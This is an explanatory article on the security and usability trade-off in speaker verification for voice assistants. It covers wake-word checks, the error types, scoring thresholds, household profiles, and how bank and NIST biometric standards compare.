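# The security and usability trade-off in speaker verification for consumer voice assistants

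## What does a voice assistant check before it acts?

Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person who has already given samples of it. Some banks use it to admit callers to their accounts. Voice assistants, the programs such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant that answer spoken requests on phones and smart speakers, use the same technique, though often for less sensitive purposes, such as working out whose calendar to read or whose music to play. The check can wrongly accept a stranger or wrongly reject the owner. Making it stricter reduces the first error but increases the second, which creates the trade-off between security and usability. A voice assistant also has to recognize the words correctly, and mistakes about the words need different remedies from mistakes about the speaker.

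### A visitor in the kitchen

Suppose a visitor asks a friend's smart speaker, which she has never used before, to play some jazz, then to read out the friend's messages, then to order batteries. Before acting on each request, the assistant makes up to four checks: whether it heard the wake word, what the command was, whether her voice matches one in the household, and whether the action is allowed.

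The wake word is the word or phrase that starts an assistant listening for a command, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". An Amazon Echo monitors sound for an acoustic pattern that matches it and by default sends no audio to Amazon until it finds one, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Amazon's servers then recheck the same audio with more computing power and end the stream if they do not find the word. Apple describes running both steps on the device, with a small, low-power detector that is always on and a larger model that rechecks whatever the detector picks out. The visitor says the word clearly, so she passes both checks, which do not test who is speaking.

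After the wake word, Alexa transcribes the recording and uses the transcript to work out what to do. It can mishear the command as well as the wake word. In Amazon's example, Alexa mistakes a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston. Apple also checks at this stage whether the speech was meant for Siri. Its software analyzes the whole utterance, because a real request tends to resemble a question or an instruction, while an accidental activation may continue into something like "Let's go grab lunch". The visitor's three requests are ordinary and cause no difficulty.

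The voice comparison is the only one of the four checks that concerns the visitor herself. The assistant compares her speech with the residents' stored profiles. She has no profile, so the correct result is no match. What the assistant does next depends on her request.

Recognising a voice makes very little difference to a music request, which the assistant plays either way. A HomePod, Apple's smart speaker, plays a guest's request from the primary user's account without changing that person's taste profile, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*. When Alexa+, the newest version of Alexa, recognises a voice, Amazon promises songs that suit that person's taste instead of whatever the household has been playing.

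The voice comparison matters more for private information such as messages. A HomePod reads messages aloud only after a member of the household has set up both voice recognition and Apple's Personal Requests feature. For some requests, it may also send a notification to the owner's iPhone and wait for confirmation. This is a step-up check, an extra proof of identity that a system requires only before a sensitive action. A PIN can serve the same purpose. Google's smart speakers treat an unmatched voice as a guest's and withhold "personal results", according to Google's *Turn on voice recognition with Voice Match*.

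Alexa accepts spoken orders by default. The friend can require a spoken code, or can restrict ordering to recognised voices with a setting described in Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. If the friend has done neither, the order for batteries can go through without any check on who placed it. Amazon's *Add Personalization to Your Alexa Skill*, a guide for outside developers, describes a similar case as expected behaviour. Mary, a guest at John and Jane's house, asks Alexa for a ride. Alexa does not recognise her voice, so the ride goes on John's ride-hailing account, which he has linked to the Amazon account on the device.

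Any check except recognition of the command can be absent. On some devices, a button press replaces the wake word. Alexa's Follow Up Mode lets people make further requests without repeating the wake word, and Amazon turns it on for compatible Echo devices when a customer joins Alexa+, so the visitor might need to say "Alexa" only once for all three requests. Assistants can't compare voices if nobody has enrolled, and Google doesn't offer voice comparison in cars, according to its *Allow personal results on your Assistant-enabled devices*. If the owner turns voice matching off and then allows personal results again, anyone can access them, according to Google's *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays*. A smart display can even show upcoming calendar events without a request, and anyone nearby can read them.

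### Verification, identification and their errors

Telling voices apart covers two tasks. Gales (2013), in *Speaker Verification and Identification*, sums up identification as the question "who am I?" and verification as "am I who I claim to be?"

Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to one enrolled person. Anyone who says "Hey Siri" to a phone is implicitly claiming to be its owner. NIST (2024), the US standards institute, similarly defines the task for its evaluations as determining whether a person is present in a recording, given that person's enrolment data.

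Speaker identification means deciding which of several enrolled people is speaking, or that none of them is. If two parents and two teenagers have enrolled on the kitchen speaker, "What's on my calendar?" could refer to any of four calendars, or to none of them if a visitor is asking. Gutierrez-Osuna, in *Speaker recognition*, calls the task open-set identification when the person speaking may not be enrolled. A smart speaker needs to allow for this because homes have visitors. Unlike verification, identification can also confuse two enrolled people, so that one teenager hears the other's appointments. Apple advises HomePod users to correct Siri aloud if it calls them by the wrong name.

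Companies do not always distinguish between speaker identification and verification when describing their products. Apple calls the check on an iPhone speaker identification, although it checks for a single owner and is therefore verification in the sense used here. In the companies' help pages, "voice recognition" usually means recognising the person rather than working out the words, which is speech recognition.

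Both tasks begin with enrolment, the recording of a user's speech to build a voice profile, a stored numerical description of the voice. A new iPhone owner enrols by reading five short phrases aloud, including "Siri, how's the weather?" Amazon's speaker recognition feature is called voice ID, and Google's is called Voice Match. From each later utterance, the software computes a speaker vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the voice, and scores how similar it is to the profile. The software accepts a match if the score is above a set value, called the threshold. A user who usually passes may score below the threshold when hoarse.

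Three errors matter from here on:

- A false wake is an activation when nobody said the wake word. A family is discussing an election over dinner and the Echo lights up; "election" is one of the sound-alikes for "Alexa" that Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification* lists.
- An impostor accept is an acceptance of another person's voice as the enrolled user's. A brother says "Hey Siri" to his own phone and his sister's wakes as well. The word "impostor" suggests deceit, but he need not have intended anything.
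- A false reject is a refusal or missed activation when the enrolled user speaks correctly. A driver says "Hey Siri" on a noisy road and nothing happens.

Amazon uses "false wake" a little more broadly, to include someone saying "Alexa" on the radio or television. That does not count as a false wake here, because the device detected the right word, though from the wrong source.

Engineers also measure these errors in different units. They usually count false wakes per hour, day or month, because a device that monitors sound all day has no natural number of attempts to divide by. They express false rejects as a share of the times the owner said the phrase, and impostor accepts as a share of other people's attempts.

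Raising the threshold reduces impostor accepts but increases false rejects. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equally frequent. Suppose that, at a loose setting, a phone accepts its owner's brother in 20 of 100 attempts and rejects its owner in 1 of 100. At a strict setting, it accepts the brother in 1 and rejects the owner in 20. At a setting in between, it makes each error 6 times in 100, so its equal error rate is 6 per cent. This figure is convenient for comparing systems, but it does not show which setting a company has chosen for its product, because the company may consider one error much worse than the other.

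### Who spoke, and what they said

A phone that checks both the speaker and the words can meet four situations, since each can be right or wrong. One is the intended use, and Apple listed the other three as kinds of unintended activation in a 2018 article on "Hey Siri". The table shows what has gone wrong if the phone wakes in each of these three. Its examples of phrases that resemble the trigger, "seriously" and "cereal", come from later Apple material.

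| Who is speaking | The wake word, "Hey Siri" | A similar phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled user | Intended activation. If the phone does not wake, that is a false reject. | Unintended activation: the owner says "seriously" and the phone wakes. This is a false wake. |
| Someone else | Unintended activation: a colleague says "Hey Siri" and the owner's phone wakes. This is an impostor accept. | Unintended activation: a colleague says "cereal" and the owner's phone wakes. The words and the person are both wrong. |

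Wake-word detection is meant to reject speech that isn't the wake word, and speaker verification is meant to reject speakers other than the owner. Neither can do much to prevent the errors the other is meant to catch. If the owner says "seriously" and the detector mistakes it for the wake word, even a perfect voice check will allow the activation, because the voice is the owner's. If a colleague clearly says "Hey Siri", a better wake-word detector only makes the phone more likely to wake.

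The checks overlap in the bottom right-hand cell, which Apple called the most annoying false activation of all. In that case, a voice check can stop an activation that the word detector should have stopped. Apple reported that its voice check was impressively effective against the detector's mistakes, but in 2018 it was not yet training the check for that purpose. It measured the check on the assumption that every utterance reaching it contained "Hey Siri".

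Some researchers combine the speaker and phrase checks in a single task. The conventional task in the *Text-dependent Speaker Verification (TdSV) Challenge 2024* (2024), a competition built on recordings of set phrases, requires a system to determine whether the target person spoke a specific phrase. The system should reject a recording if either the speaker or the phrase is wrong. Consumer assistants mostly use separate components for the two checks, so a low error rate in one is little evidence of how well the other works.

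### A personal phone and a shared smart speaker

A phone normally has one owner, so its maker can let the voice check decide whether it wakes. On the iPhone, the check runs right after the software confirms the trigger phrase, when it has only a word or two of speech to use. Apple runs the check again after the rest of the request arrives, and the extra speech allows a more reliable decision. If the check works, a visitor who says "Hey Siri" to the owner's phone gets no response.

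A shared smart speaker commonly wakes for anyone and uses the voice only to choose whose data to draw on. Google's Voice Match makes "Hey Google" work on an Android phone and brings personal results to a smart speaker, according to Google's account settings. If a user removes Voice Match from every device, Google explains, the phone stops responding to "Hey Google", but shared devices still respond to it.

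The table has to be read differently for a shared device. Waking to someone else's voice is a fault on a personal phone but ordinary use on a kitchen speaker, where an impostor accept occurs only if the software mistakes a visitor for a member of the household. After a false reject, a phone stays silent, but a kitchen speaker answers its owner as a guest, and the owner may not notice the failure. When Alexa does not recognise an enrolled person, for example because of poor sound quality, it falls back on the Amazon account the device belongs to. Amazon tells developers that "Personalization isn't authentication" and that they cannot rely on it when they need to know who somebody is.

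The fallback for an unrecognised voice is usually just a little less convenient for the owner, but it can remove a safeguard for children. A parent can create a voice ID for a child so that Alexa applies parental controls whenever it recognises the child's voice. If Alexa fails to recognise the voice, it does not apply the controls, so an unrecognised child has more freedom than a recognised one. For parents who want certainty, Amazon offers a children's mode for the whole device, which applies to everyone who uses it, whatever their voice.

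## How is a voice scored, and what does a stricter threshold cost?

A voice assistant decides whether it recognises a speaker by comparing a score with a threshold. If it doesn't recognise its owner, a phone may stay silent and a kitchen speaker may treat the owner as a guest. In 2018 Apple described how the iPhone computed this score for a system called Personalized Hey Siri, and published the system's error rates. Apple has since changed the enrolment phrases and the voice model, and its description of the iOS 17 version includes no error rates. The 2018 figures therefore describe an older system, although research systems published in 2026 still reduce speech to vectors and compare them with the formula Apple used.

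### From five phrases to a score

In 2018, a new iPhone owner enrolled by saying "Hey Siri" three times, then "Hey Siri, how is the weather today?" and "Hey Siri, it's me." The phone computed a speaker vector from each recording and stored the five vectors as the owner's voice profile.

The software computed a vector in two stages. It first divided the phrase into 17 short stretches and averaged 26 measurements of the sound's frequency content over each, which produced 442 numbers however fast or slowly the owner spoke. Those numbers reflected the words and the room as well as the voice. A neural network then converted them into a vector of 100 numbers, intended to keep what was particular to the voice and discard the rest.

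Apple trained the network to identify which of 16,000 users had spoken, using about 150 utterances from each. It then removed the final layer, which made the identification, and used the output of the layer before it as the speaker vector. To identify speakers accurately, the network had to produce similar numbers at that layer whenever the same person spoke, and different numbers for different people. Apple relied on this also holding for new owners, whose voices were not in the training data.

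When somebody said "Hey Siri", the phone computed a vector from the new utterance and compared it with every vector in the profile. For each pair it calculated a cosine score: it multiplied the two vectors number by number, added up the products, and divided the total by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if they have nothing in common. The phone then took the average:

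score = [cos(x, v₁) + cos(x, v₂) + … + cos(x, vₙ)] / n

Here x is the vector of the new utterance, and v₁ to vₙ are the vectors in the profile. The phone woke if the score was above a fixed threshold, whose value Apple did not publish. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the owner speaks while out of breath from climbing stairs. The five comparisons give 0.66, 0.71, 0.58, 0.47 and 0.63. Their average is 0.61, so the phone wakes even though one comparison is below 0.5.

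The phone added the vector from each accepted utterance to the profile until the profile held 40 vectors. People usually enrol in one quiet sitting, so the first five recordings contain little of the variation of daily use. Later utterances include some spoken in the kitchen, in the car or in a groggy morning voice. The phone also kept the "Hey Siri" audio for each vector, which let it rebuild the profile when Apple issued a better network.

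### When the wrong voice joins the profile

Growing a profile this way works only if the phone has accepted the right person. If it accepts the owner's brother, it adds his vector to the profile and then compares the owner's voice partly with his. Apple warned that enough of these mistakes early on could corrupt a profile, causing the phone to reject the owner, accept other people, or both.

A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why early mistakes matter most. Suppose that two utterances by the same person typically score 0.7 against each other, that an utterance by the owner and one by his brother score 0.2, and that the threshold is 0.5. Soon after enrolment, the phone wrongly accepts four of the brother's utterances, perhaps while both men have colds. The profile now holds five vectors from the owner and four from his brother. The owner's average falls to 0.48 and the brother's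 is only 0.42, so the phone responds to neither of them. After eight such mistakes, the brother averages 0.51 and the owner 0.39, so the phone accepts the brother and rejects the owner. In a full profile with 36 of the owner's utterances, the brother's four would lower the owner's average only to 0.65.

Apple protected against this by recording five phrases at enrolment, which gave every profile a reliable start. In 2018 Apple imagined eventually dropping these phrases and letting a profile grow from nothing as its owner used the phone, but the iOS 17 version still began with five recorded phrases. Microsoft's *Characteristics and limitations of Speaker Recognition*, a guide for companies building voice checks into their own software, advises developers to enrol the same person several times under the conditions in which they expect people to use the product. This also captures variety, without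 relying on the system's own decisions.

### Short phrases, noise and distance

A person says "Hey Siri" slightly differently each time. Because the phrase lasts only about a second, one strained vowel or clipped consonant can shift the whole vector, whereas it would have little effect in a long recording. The owner's scores then spread out and overlap more with other people's, so no threshold can fully separate the two groups.

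*FineSpeaker* (2026) reports how error rises as recordings get shorter, using VoxCeleb1, a standard test made from celebrities' speech on YouTube. The system it introduces had an equal error rate of 0.67 per cent with full recordings, 1.7 per cent with two seconds of speech, 3.8 per cent with one second, and 9.1 per cent with half a second. ECAPA-TDNN, an older and widely used voice network, did worse at every length and reached 18.6 per cent at half a second.

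VoxCeleb1 contains celebrities' unscripted speech, whereas an iPhone owner enrols with much the same words that the phone later checks. A fixed phrase removes one source of variation, so a one-second wake phrase should be easier to judge than one second of arbitrary speech. Training on short speech also helps. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Keyword Spotting for User-Defined Keywords Leveraging Text-Independent Speaker Verification*, further trained a very small voice network on spoken keywords, most of them under a second long. On new speakers' keywords of similar length, the network's equal error rate fell from 22.2 to 8.4 per cent. The extra training made almost no difference on a collection with longer utterances.

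Noise and distance can also lower the score, because a speaker vector is supposed to leave out the surroundings but never does so completely. When an owner speaks from across a large room, the microphone picks up echoes from the walls. In a car it picks up the engine and the wind. The new vector then differs from those in a profile recorded up close in a quiet bedroom, even though the voice is the same. In 2018 Apple named large rooms, cars and wind as conditions that remained difficult, on anecdotal evidence. It reported success in later work with adding noise and echo to some of the training recordings. Microsoft advises developers to match the microphone, surroundings and speaking style between enrolment and use, though it concedes that this can be hard.

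In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such conditions by making 26 damaged versions of the VoxCeleb1 recordings, using noise, simulated room echo, filters and the kinds of compression found in phone calls and audio files. A publicly available network had an equal error rate of 1.6 per cent on the original recordings and 7.2 per cent on the damaged versions. After the researchers retrained it on far more varied speech, including artificially damaged recordings, the rates fell to 0.35 and 2.0 per cent, but the rate on damaged speech was still more than five times the rate on the originals.

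### What Apple measured in 2018

Apple compared three ways of turning the summary of the sound into a speaker vector: a linear formula, a small neural network, and a larger network with four layers of 256 units. The figures people usually quote come from the larger network.

| Version | Equal error rate (voice check alone) | False wakes (full system) | False rejects (full system) | Impostor accepts (full system) |
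|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 8.0% | 2 a month | 9.8% | 11.9% |
| Small network | 5.3% | 1 a month | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| Larger network | 4.3% | 1 a month | 5.2% | 3.2% |

The equal error rates come from 200 randomly chosen users, whose average pitch was spread evenly from 75 hertz (a deep voice) to 250 hertz (a high one). Apple tested the full system, including the wake-word detector, on 2,800 hours of podcasts and other audio in which nobody said the phrase, and on recordings of 150 men and women who did say it.

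The false-wake figure is based on very few events. A month of continuous audio is about 730 hours, so if Apple counted months that way, the whole test lasted less than four months, and one false wake a month means about four in total. A count that small is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3 to 2.7 a month, so the fall from two a month to one may be partly due to chance. The fall in impostor accepts, from 11.9 to 3.2 per cent, is too large to dismiss so easily, though Apple did not publish how many attempts by other people it tested.

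The 5.2 per cent of false rejects also mixes two causes. An owner's "Hey Siri" can fail because the detector did not recognise the words or because the voice check did not recognise the owner, so some of these failures have little to do with the voice threshold. The user cannot tell which check failed, because the phone does nothing in either case. Apple researchers have since used enrolment recordings to help recognise the words as well. In *Improving Voice Trigger Detection with Metric Learning*, Nayak, Higuchi and colleagues note that a detector trained without regard to who is speaking typically does worse for under-represented groups, such as people with accents. By comparing each new utterance with the user's own enrolment phrases, they cut missed activations by 38 per cent relative to an ordinary detector.

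Apple's rates also suggest that if the owner makes nine out of ten attempts, about 0.4 per cent of the utterances that pass come from somebody else. The phone adds 35 utterances to the profile after enrolment, so only about one profile in eight would contain at least one vector from the wrong speaker. But that is an average over ordinary pairs of voices. If a brother makes half of all the attempts and 20 per cent of his pass, about six of the 35 utterances would be his.

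### Accuracy since 2018

Speaker verification has improved greatly on long recordings of free speech. VoxCeleb1 contains more than 100,000 utterances by 1,251 people, and *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports results on its original test list. The i-vector, an early statistical method, had an equal error rate of 8.8 per cent, and ECAPA-TDNN later reached 0.8 per cent. The retrained network of Borodin and colleagues reached its 0.35 per cent using only four seconds of each recording. Its error rate was about three times as high on a harder list from the same collection.

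A competition that uses fixed phrases is closer to what a phone does. In the *Text-dependent Speaker Verification (TdSV) Challenge 2024*, competitors worked with ten phrases, including "OK Google" and "My voice is my password", which volunteers had recorded in everyday surroundings in Iran. Each speaker enrolled by repeating a phrase three times. A team called Naïve combined three voice networks with a separate check on the words and had an equal error rate of 1.3 per cent. The system described in *The SVASR System for Text-dependent Speaker Verification (TdSV) AAIC Challenge 2024* (Molavi and Khodadadi, 2024) came second with 1.35 per cent.

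Molavi and Khodadadi first used speech recognition to reject recordings with the wrong phrase, then compared voices. On the contest's main scale, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than ignoring the recording, their system scored 0.0452 overall. When they tested only its ability to tell the right phrase from a wrong one spoken by the same person, it scored 0.0006. With ten known phrases, checking the words was nearly trivial, and almost all the remaining error came from telling speakers apart.

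An equal error rate of 1.3 per cent is less than a third of Apple's 4.3 per cent, but the tests differ. Most of the contest's phrases are longer than "Hey Siri", and a competitor can use several large networks that would drain a phone's battery if they ran all day. Hu and colleagues worked within limits closer to those of a small device. Their whole system, which recognises both words and voice, has about 1.55 million parameters and enrols a user from a single utterance. Its equal error rate was between 8 and 9 per cent on two of their four test sets.

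In work published from 2024 to 2026, good systems have error rates well below 1 per cent at the equal-error setting when given several seconds of clear speech. Error rates of several per cent are still common with about a second of speech or very little computing power. Borodin and colleagues themselves caution that a rate below 1 per cent on VoxCeleb1 does not prove that a system will perform well in ordinary use.

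### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on how much each error costs and how often other people try. Let p be the share of attempts that the enrolled user makes. Somebody speaks, and the software computes a score. Before hearing the voice, it would have been right to think the speaker was the user with probability p. The score changes that probability according to the likelihood ratio:

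likelihood ratio = (chance of this score if the user spoke) / (chance of this score if someone else spoke)

A likelihood ratio of 20 means the user is 20 times as likely as another person to produce such a score. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the speaker is the user are this ratio multiplied by p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the speaker is the user before the score is considered.

Accepting is a mistake only if the speaker is somebody else, so its expected cost is the cost of an impostor accept multiplied by the probability that somebody else spoke. Rejecting is a mistake only if the speaker is the user, and its expected cost is the cost of a false reject multiplied by the probability of that. Accepting is the cheaper choice when its expected cost is lower, which rearranges to:

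accept if likelihood ratio > (cost of impostor accept / cost of false reject) × (1 − p) / p

Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021) give this rule in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, a tutorial on decisions in speaker verification. They stress that nobody can learn p or the costs from the recordings, because both depend on how a company uses the system.

The Iranian phrase contest shows how much p can matter. Its organisers counted a false rejection as ten times as bad as a false acceptance, which on its own would favour a loose threshold. But they also assumed that only one attempt in a hundred came from the right person. The rule gives (1/10) × (0.99/0.01), so a system should accept only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 9.9. On a personal phone, the owner makes most of the attempts, so the threshold should be below 1 even if both errors are equally bad.

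Microsoft's speaker verification service gave each match a score between 0 and 1 and accepted scores above 0.5 unless the developer changed the threshold. Microsoft suggests that developers set a lower threshold for personalising content, where refusing the right person is a bigger nuisance than accepting the wrong one, and a higher threshold for confirming a customer's identity, as a bank might want to do.

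### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. They assume that the owner's scores and other people's scores follow two separate normal distributions (bell curves) of the same width. Given Apple's equal error rate of 4.3 per cent for its larger network, the centres of the two curves are about 3.43 standard deviations apart, and the equal-error threshold lies halfway between them. The figures also assume that the owner makes 900 of every 1,000 attempts and other people make the other 100.

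| Cost of an impostor accept, compared with a false reject | Likelihood ratio needed | False rejects | Impostor accepts | Owner refused, per 1,000 attempts | Others admitted, per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.11 | 0.9% | 14% | 8 | 14 |
| 9 times | 1 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 39 | 4 |
| 100 times | 11 | 15.5% | 0.8% | 139 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 111 | 36.5% | 0.1% | 329 | 0.1 |

If accepting somebody else and rejecting the owner are equally harmful, the phone should accept a voice even when somebody else is up to nine times as likely as the owner to produce its score. This threshold accepts 14 per cent of other people's attempts, but it makes only 22 mistakes in 1,000 attempts overall, compared with 43 at the equal-error threshold.

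If admitting the wrong person is 1,000 times as bad as refusing the owner, the phone should use a threshold so strict that it refuses the owner more than a third of the time. This can still be worthwhile because, if each refusal of the owner counts as one unit of harm, the strict setting causes about 430 units per 1,000 attempts and the loose setting about 14,000. But the owner bears almost all of the inconvenience, and gains nothing from the strict setting when they only want to set a kitchen timer.

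Apple's full system, with 5.2 per cent false rejects and 3.2 per cent impostor accepts, falls close to the middle of this range. Under the example's assumptions, those rates would suit a company that considered an impostor accept about 13 times as bad as a false reject. This estimate is rough because some of Apple's false rejects came from the wake-word detector and Apple did not explain how it weighed the errors.

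With a more accurate voice model, a strict threshold rejects the owner less often. If the equal error rate is 1 per cent and the other assumptions are unchanged, a cost ratio of 1,000 leads to about 9 per cent false rejects and 0.04 per cent impostor accepts. That is a quarter as many false rejects and fewer than half as many impostor accepts as with the 4.3 per cent system.

### The cost of strictness in tests

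Real scores may not follow bell curves, and the assumption that they do is least safe at the extremes, which determine the outcome at strict thresholds. Hu and colleagues measured the same system at a loose setting and a strict one, so their results can be used to check the assumption. In their most demanding mode, the system should wake only if the enrolled person says the chosen keyword. The attempts it should refuse include other people saying the right word and the enrolled person saying a wrong one, so the figures cover errors about both the speaker and the words. The last column of the table shows what two bell curves with the same equal error rate would predict.

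| Test collection | Equal error rate | False rejects when 10% of wrong attempts pass | False rejects when 1% of wrong attempts pass | Bell-curve prediction at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriPhrase, easy | 8.2% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 32% |
| Qualcomm keywords | 8.8% | 7.9% | 33.1% | 35% |
| Google Speech Commands | 11.1% | 12.2% | 49.8% | 45% |
| LibriPhrase, hard | 13.9% | 19.6% | 78.2% | 56% |

The prediction is close on the first three collections, which lends some support to the worked example. Cutting wrong acceptances to a tenth made refusals of the owner about four times as frequent. On the hard version of LibriPhrase, where the wrong phrases sound very much like the right one, refusals rise far more than the bell curves predict. When a few wrong attempts score almost as high as genuine ones, a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes most of the owner's attempts.

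An equal error rate alone would not have shown the size of that gap. In *Beyond ROC-AUC*, Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026) object to judging systems by a single summary figure and note that speaker verification papers often lead with the equal error rate. In their own face-matching tests, one system scored best on a measure averaged over all thresholds, but another did better at the threshold that lets through only one in 1,000 wrong matches. They recommend reporting false rejects at a stated false acceptance rate, as Hu and colleagues did.

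The rule for minimising cost needs likelihood ratios, so engineers choosing a threshold in the laboratory have to convert cosine scores into them. They fit the conversion to recordings of known speakers, and it may not suit other conditions. Brümmer and colleagues tested a verifier on very clean speech, on which its equal error rate was only about 0.1 per cent. The conversion, fitted to different data, put the threshold in the wrong place. For some values of p, the system made more mistakes than if it had ignored the voice and always given the more likely answer. A more elaborate conversion, trained on more varied recordings, largely corrected the problem.

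Some companies avoid the conversion by picking the threshold that lets through, say, 1 per cent of other people's attempts in a test. Brümmer and colleagues point out that this guarantees a rate of 1 per cent only for the recordings in that test. Error rates at the same threshold can be quite different when someone takes their phone from a quiet flat to a noisy workshop.

### Twenty requests a day, and six people at home

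At a false reject rate of 5.2 per cent, somebody who says "Hey Siri" 20 times a day would have about one failure a day on average. If the failures were independent, at least one would occur on about two days in three. But they probably cluster, because Apple found that they happen more often in moving cars and on busy pavements. A driver may have several on one journey and none at home. In the worked example, seven of the 20 daily requests would fail at the strictest setting, compared with one request every five or six days at the loosest.

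A shared speaker compares each voice with every profile in the household, so the risk of accepting an impostor grows with each person enrolled. Suppose six people have enrolled and a stranger has a 3.2 per cent chance of matching each of them, independently of the others. The stranger's chance of matching nobody is 0.968^6, or about 82 per cent. That leaves about an 18 per cent chance of matching somebody, and of hearing that person's calendar if the speaker requires no further proof. Apple measured the 3.2 per cent on phones with one owner, so this calculation illustrates how the risk grows but doesn't estimate the error rate of a HomePod or an Echo.

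Addy, Calle Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *HyVox*, tested how the number of enrolled members affects errors in a voice-recognition system for low-power devices. They assembled 20 simulated households from recordings of people with similar accents, and varied the number enrolled from 2 to 20. The equal error rate for turning away guests rose from 5.5 per cent with two members to 13.2 per cent with 20. On the same households, the rate for a more accurate conventional network rose from 0.6 to 2.4 per cent, so the increase was not limited to the less accurate system.

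When the threshold that suited two members was kept for 20, the system accepted 32.1 per cent of guests, compared with the roughly 43 per cent expected if matches were independent. A likely reason is that a guest who sounds like one member of the household often sounds like another as well, but can be accepted only once. The 18 per cent figure for six people is therefore probably somewhat too high for an ordinary stranger, though it could be too low for a visiting relative who sounds like the family.

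A smart speaker can compensate by raising its threshold as more people enrol, as Addy and colleagues designed their system to do. In a household of six, bringing a stranger's overall chance of matching any profile back down to 3.2 per cent would mean cutting the chance of matching each one to about 0.5 per cent. With the bell curves of the worked example, that change would raise false rejects of residents from about 6 to 19 per cent. Adapting the comparison to the people in a home can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets* (2021) reports that a scoring method trained to tell the members of each household apart lowered equal error rates by 28 to 39 per cent in tests on simulated households.

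## Why do assistants accept looser matches than banks and locks?

Most requests to a voice assistant do little harm if the wrong person makes them, and people make them many times a day. A strict check would therefore inconvenience the owner far more often than it would stop someone else. A bank can lose a customer's savings by accepting the wrong caller, but it hears from each customer less often, and its staff can ask questions when a voice doesn't match. Those differences justify a higher threshold for a bank than for a kitchen speaker. They don't show that a high threshold keeps a bank account safe, and cheap voice cloning has made it a weaker safeguard.

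### A kitchen, a phone call and a front door

| | Home assistant | Bank's telephone line | Voice-operated door or car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a wrong acceptance | Usually small, but larger for messages and orders | Stolen money, exposed account details | Burglary or a stolen car |
| Requests | Perhaps 20 a day | Perhaps one a month per customer | A few a day |
| Microphone and noise | Across a room, often with music or a television on | Close to the mouth, but over a phone line | Close, but outdoors with wind and traffic |
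| Length of speech | About a second for the wake word, then a short command | Several seconds of conversation, or a set phrase | A short phrase |
| Legitimate users | Everyone in the household | Usually one per account | A household, or a car's regular drivers |
| After a refusal | A phone stays silent, and a shared speaker treats the owner as a guest | Staff ask security questions or send a code | The owner uses a key, keypad or phone |

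The entries for doors and cars describe the conditions in which such a product would have to work. The closest uses with published error limits are unlocking a phone and signing in to an online service.

A given error rate causes more trouble when people make more requests. Suppose a bank's voice check refuses the right caller one time in five. A customer who phones once a month would be refused two or three times a year, and would then have to answer a security question. Someone who makes 20 requests a day to an assistant with the same error rate would be refused four times a day.

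Each failure to recognize the user also takes away more of an assistant's usefulness than of a bank's. A cook with flour on her hands asks for a timer so she doesn't have to wash them and pick up her phone. If the assistant refuses her twice, she has to do that anyway, and it would have been quicker not to ask. A refused bank customer still gets into the account, but more slowly. Microsoft advises banks to offer refused customers another way in, such as a code sent to their phone.

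Banks can have much more speech to check than voice assistants do. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sold call centres a caller check named Voice ID, which was separate from Alexa's voice ID. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* explains that staff first confirmed a new caller's identity in some other way. The software then needed 30 seconds of speech, not counting silence, to enrol the caller, and by default 10 seconds to verify them on later calls. An iPhone has about one second of speech to check before it responds to "Hey Siri".

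Not every supplier requires that much speech. According to NICE's *Voice Biometrics for Live Agents*, 0.5 to 3 seconds of ordinary conversation is enough. But the system in *FineSpeaker* made more than five times as many errors with half a second of speech as with two seconds, so a bank that used only half a second would have much weaker evidence of who was calling.

### Limits for high-security use

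NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government agencies, require that a biometric system, which recognises people by their bodies or behaviour, accept no more than one stranger in 10,000 in every demographic group. That is also the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN at the first attempt. The earlier limit was one in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. NIST also advises that a system should refuse the right person less than 5 per cent of the time.

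The guidelines exclude voice systems, however accurate they are: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." The capitals mark an absolute requirement. Even a face or fingerprint counts only in combination with a physical device the user has, and agencies must always offer an alternative that doesn't involve biometrics.

NIST gives several reasons for limiting biometrics in general, not voice specifically. The one-in-10,000 figure describes strangers who are not trying to impersonate anyone, so it provides no assurance against deliberate impersonation. Biometric characteristics are also not secret, since other people can often obtain them online.

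The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for signing in without passwords, does not exclude voice. Its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) mentions products that combine face and voice recognition. Google sets its own limits for unlocking Android phones in Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*. The table compares the three sets of limits. Its last column covers deliberate attacks, such as holding up a photograph or playing a recording.

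| Standard | Strangers accepted | Right person refused | Deliberate attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (voice excluded) | 1 in 10,000 | Under 5% (advised) | Under 7% (advised) |
| FIDO levels 1 and 2 | 1% in the laboratory; maker attests to 1 in 10,000 | 7% in the laboratory; maker attests to 5% | 15% at level 1, 7% at level 2 |
| FIDO levels 1+ and 2+ | 1 in 10,000 in the laboratory | 5% in the laboratory | 15% at level 1+, 7% at level 2+ |
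| Android Class 3 | 1 in 50,000 | 10% | 7% |
| Android Class 2 | 1 in 50,000 | 10% | 20% |
| Android Class 1 | 1 in 50,000 | 10% | 30% |

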